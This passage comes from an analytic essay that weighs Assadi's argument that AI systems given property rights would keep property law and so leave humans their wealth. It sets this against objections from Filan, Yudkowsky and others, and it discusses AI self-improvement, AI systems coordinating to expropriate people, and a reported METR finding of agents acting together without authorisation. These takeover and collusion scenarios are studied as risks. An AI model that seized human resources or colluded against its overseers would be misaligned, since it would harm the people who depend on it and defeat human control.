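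Assadi also cites Russia after the revolution of 1917, when the Bolsheviks took over factories and seized farmers' grain. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. But the civil war caused part of this collapse, and the Bolsheviks took property from people who were running farms and factories, while the people in Assadi's future would only be collecting income.

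Japan's land reform after the Second World War is a closer comparison, and it counts against him. The government, under American occupation, forced landlords to sell more than a third of the country's farmland at fixed prices that inflation soon made almost worthless. The tenants already farming the land became its owners. Farm output rose, and the economy then grew very fast. The landlords kept their homes and usually some land, so this wasn't total expropriation. But it shows that a society can take a great deal from people who live off rent without wrecking its economy, as long as everybody else believes the taking will stop there.

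### Three rules that could replace ours

Assadi thinks property law lasts because everyone expects everyone else to follow it, so AI systems would abandon it only if they could all settle on another rule that suited them better. He considers three alternatives.

A single AI system might own everything. It would have no other owners to reassure and no reason to fear that its own property would be taken next. To reach that position, it would probably have to get far ahead of other systems by improving itself. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of the total takes twice as much research as the last. If AI systems do the research and r is 2, one doubling makes them four times as productive, so the next takes half as long. If r is 0.5,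 the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long and progress slows.

He puts the chance that r is above 1 at perhaps 50 percent, though he calls the data extremely noisy. But he gives only a 5 to 10 percent chance of a runaway improvement in software, because the supply of chips would stay fixed and the systems would have to produce all their own data. A system can discover new facts about chess without data from outside its computer, but not about geography.

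The AI systems that were best at coordinating might instead keep property for themselves. If they could agree on anything without difficulty, they wouldn't need property law to keep the peace. Some researchers imagine AI systems proving their intentions by showing one another their code. Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to the AI systems built on them, and that rational parties can still fail to agree because they hide what they know or can't bind their future selves. Two sides could build a "treaty bot" together to enforce a deal, but one of them might secretly put a back door in it.

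METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 on AI agents that had acted together without authorisation. This is good evidence that agents can organise themselves and break rules, but those agents owned nothing that the rules protected, so we can't infer how AI systems that own property would behave.

Assadi also argues that unequal skill at coordinating doesn't usually lead to theft. Amazon has legal structures that a man selling ice cream on the beach may never understand, yet it doesn't take his cart. But if Amazon did take it, the case would go before judges who don't work for Amazon. The comparison would be much weaker if AI systems ran the courts.

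The last possibility is a rule that only AI systems can own property, whatever their skills. Assadi replies that most natural divisions between groups don't lead to wars of extermination, and that future alliances might well include both people and machines. He thinks denying AI systems any rights would make the line between them and people more important, as slavery did. After the Haitian Revolution, for example, the new ruler ordered the killing of the remaining French.

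This is the weakest of his answers. The clear line between people and software already weakened Hanson's argument from fear, and it would also make such a rule easy for strangers to follow without talking to each other. Owning property would give AI systems a reason to value property law, but it wouldn't blur that line.

All of Assadi's answers rely on gradual progress. He points out that AI systems have uneven skills: at the end of 2025, when he wrote, they could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. Examples like that date quickly, but his argument requires only that AI systems gain different skills at different times. They would then spend years working alongside people and acquiring property under human law before people became unnecessary. He thinks expropriation is much more likely if a separate, very powerful society of AI systems suddenly meets ours,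 as the British met the Tasmanians. The Cherokee, however, lost their land after decades of treaties and trade with the United States.

### Filan's objections

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi on his podcast AXRP in February 2026, wasn't convinced that AI systems would identify with idle human owners. The systems could distinguish between those who do something useful and those who don't. Taking property from people then wouldn't threaten any working AI system.

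Assadi replies that every working system will eventually become useless. Filan answers that a system may avoid this if its designers can keep upgrading it. Assadi asks why people couldn't be upgraded too, perhaps as digital copies of their brains. Filan points out that engineers can design software to be easy to upgrade, while brains evolved without anyone planning for upgrades.

Upgrades are a serious problem for Assadi's argument. A system that cares about some goal, rather than its own survival, could spend its savings on a better successor with the same goal. The owner would always be a working system, so it would gain little from a rule that protects idle owners.

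Filan also notes that progress could end once somebody builds the best AI system that physics allows. If everyone could see that point coming, the argument might fail. The final generation would have no successors to fear, so it could rob everyone weaker. The generation before it would know that sparing people wouldn't change this, so it would have less reason to spare them, and so on back to the present. Assadi suggests that changes in fashion and in how companies are organised could keep making old systems obsolete even after science was finished. The argument would also fail in this way only if everyone knew roughly when progress would end, and they may not.

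Robbery is more tempting for AI systems than for people because AI systems can copy themselves. If the other states conquered Alaska, they would get its land but no extra copies of themselves. A strong AI system that destroyed weaker ones could run more copies of itself on their computers. Assadi replies that computers are easier to break than land, so the threatened systems could wreck their data centre and leave nothing to steal. People could do something similar with power stations and chip factories, though they need these things themselves.

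Filan's best evidence is how people treat pigs. If the strong spared the weak for fear of someone stronger treating them the same way, people who expect more capable AI should stop killing pigs, to set a good example. Assadi replies that most people have never thought about this, whereas AI systems will always know that newer ones are coming. But people who work on the risks from AI have thought about it a great deal, and Filan believes that most of them still eat meat. This suggests that being able to imagine a stronger party isn't enough to make people restrain themselves, though it doesn't refute Assadi, because eating less meat would not obviously influence a future AI system.

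Assadi and Filan also disagree about who would pay to develop AI systems that could keep their own wages. Assadi says companies would train systems that wanted to hand the money over, which would give the companies a commercial reason to get the systems' goals right. Filan objects that a company able to do that could probably also train them to leave people alone, and then nobody would need the property rights for protection. Assadi answers that AI systems' values may drift over many generations, so property law would still protect people if good training eventually failed. He would also accept a compromise that lets the company keep a stake in what the system earns.

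### Seventy-seven dollars

Some people hope that AI systems would spare us simply because we would cost them so little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, tests this on a future AI system that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for the Earth would cost it the share of sunlight that falls on our planet. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius of about 6,400 kilometres, at a distance of 150 million kilometres, so its share is:

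(6,400 ÷ (2 × 150,000,000))² = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is less than one part in two billion. Yudkowsky compares it to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send $77 to everyone who asks, only to people he wants to give it to.

Someone won't pay $77 for a biscuit, even if he would enjoy it that much, when he can buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, to keep the Earth's sunlight through trade, people would have to do more with it, by the AI system's standards, than the system could. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. The theory of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade, assuming both go on existing, but it doesn't show that either would gain more by trading than by taking the other's land.

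This is a good argument against relying on an AI system's generosity, and he claims no more than that. It doesn't show that a system would steal. Arnault doesn't steal $77 from the strangers he declines to give it to, and he would risk far more than he gained if he tried.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Assadi's employer, Mechanize, makes a case of this kind. He answers that AI systems would start out inside existing law and would gain more by trading there than by fighting. He is probably right about the beginning, when AI systems would depend on people for chips, electricity and customers. Later they might need only one another, and his answer would then depend on something like Assadi's, that AI systems would keep the law for their own benefit and it would still cover people.

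Existing law also has gaps, such as access to sunlight. In 1959 a Florida court let the Fontainebleau Hotel in Miami Beach build an extension that shaded the pool of the hotel next door, because American landowners generally have no right to the light that crosses a neighbour's property. People could own all the land on Earth and still freeze if someone lawfully built solar collectors between them and the Sun. Governments would have to create a right to sunlight before AI systems became powerful enough to oppose it.

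AI systems would give up very little by sparing us, which helps Assadi's argument. By the same break-even rule as before, AI systems that already had everything else in the solar system would lose by taking the Earth's sunlight if this added more than a one-in-two-billion chance of losing the rest. Almost any doubt about what the other systems would do might be enough to deter them. But the fear of being robbed next would protect people less when they owned more, and they will own nearly everything when AI systems first become able to take it. If people still held 90 percent of all wealth, the average AI owner would gain by joining a robbery unless it added more than a 90 percent chance of losing everything later.
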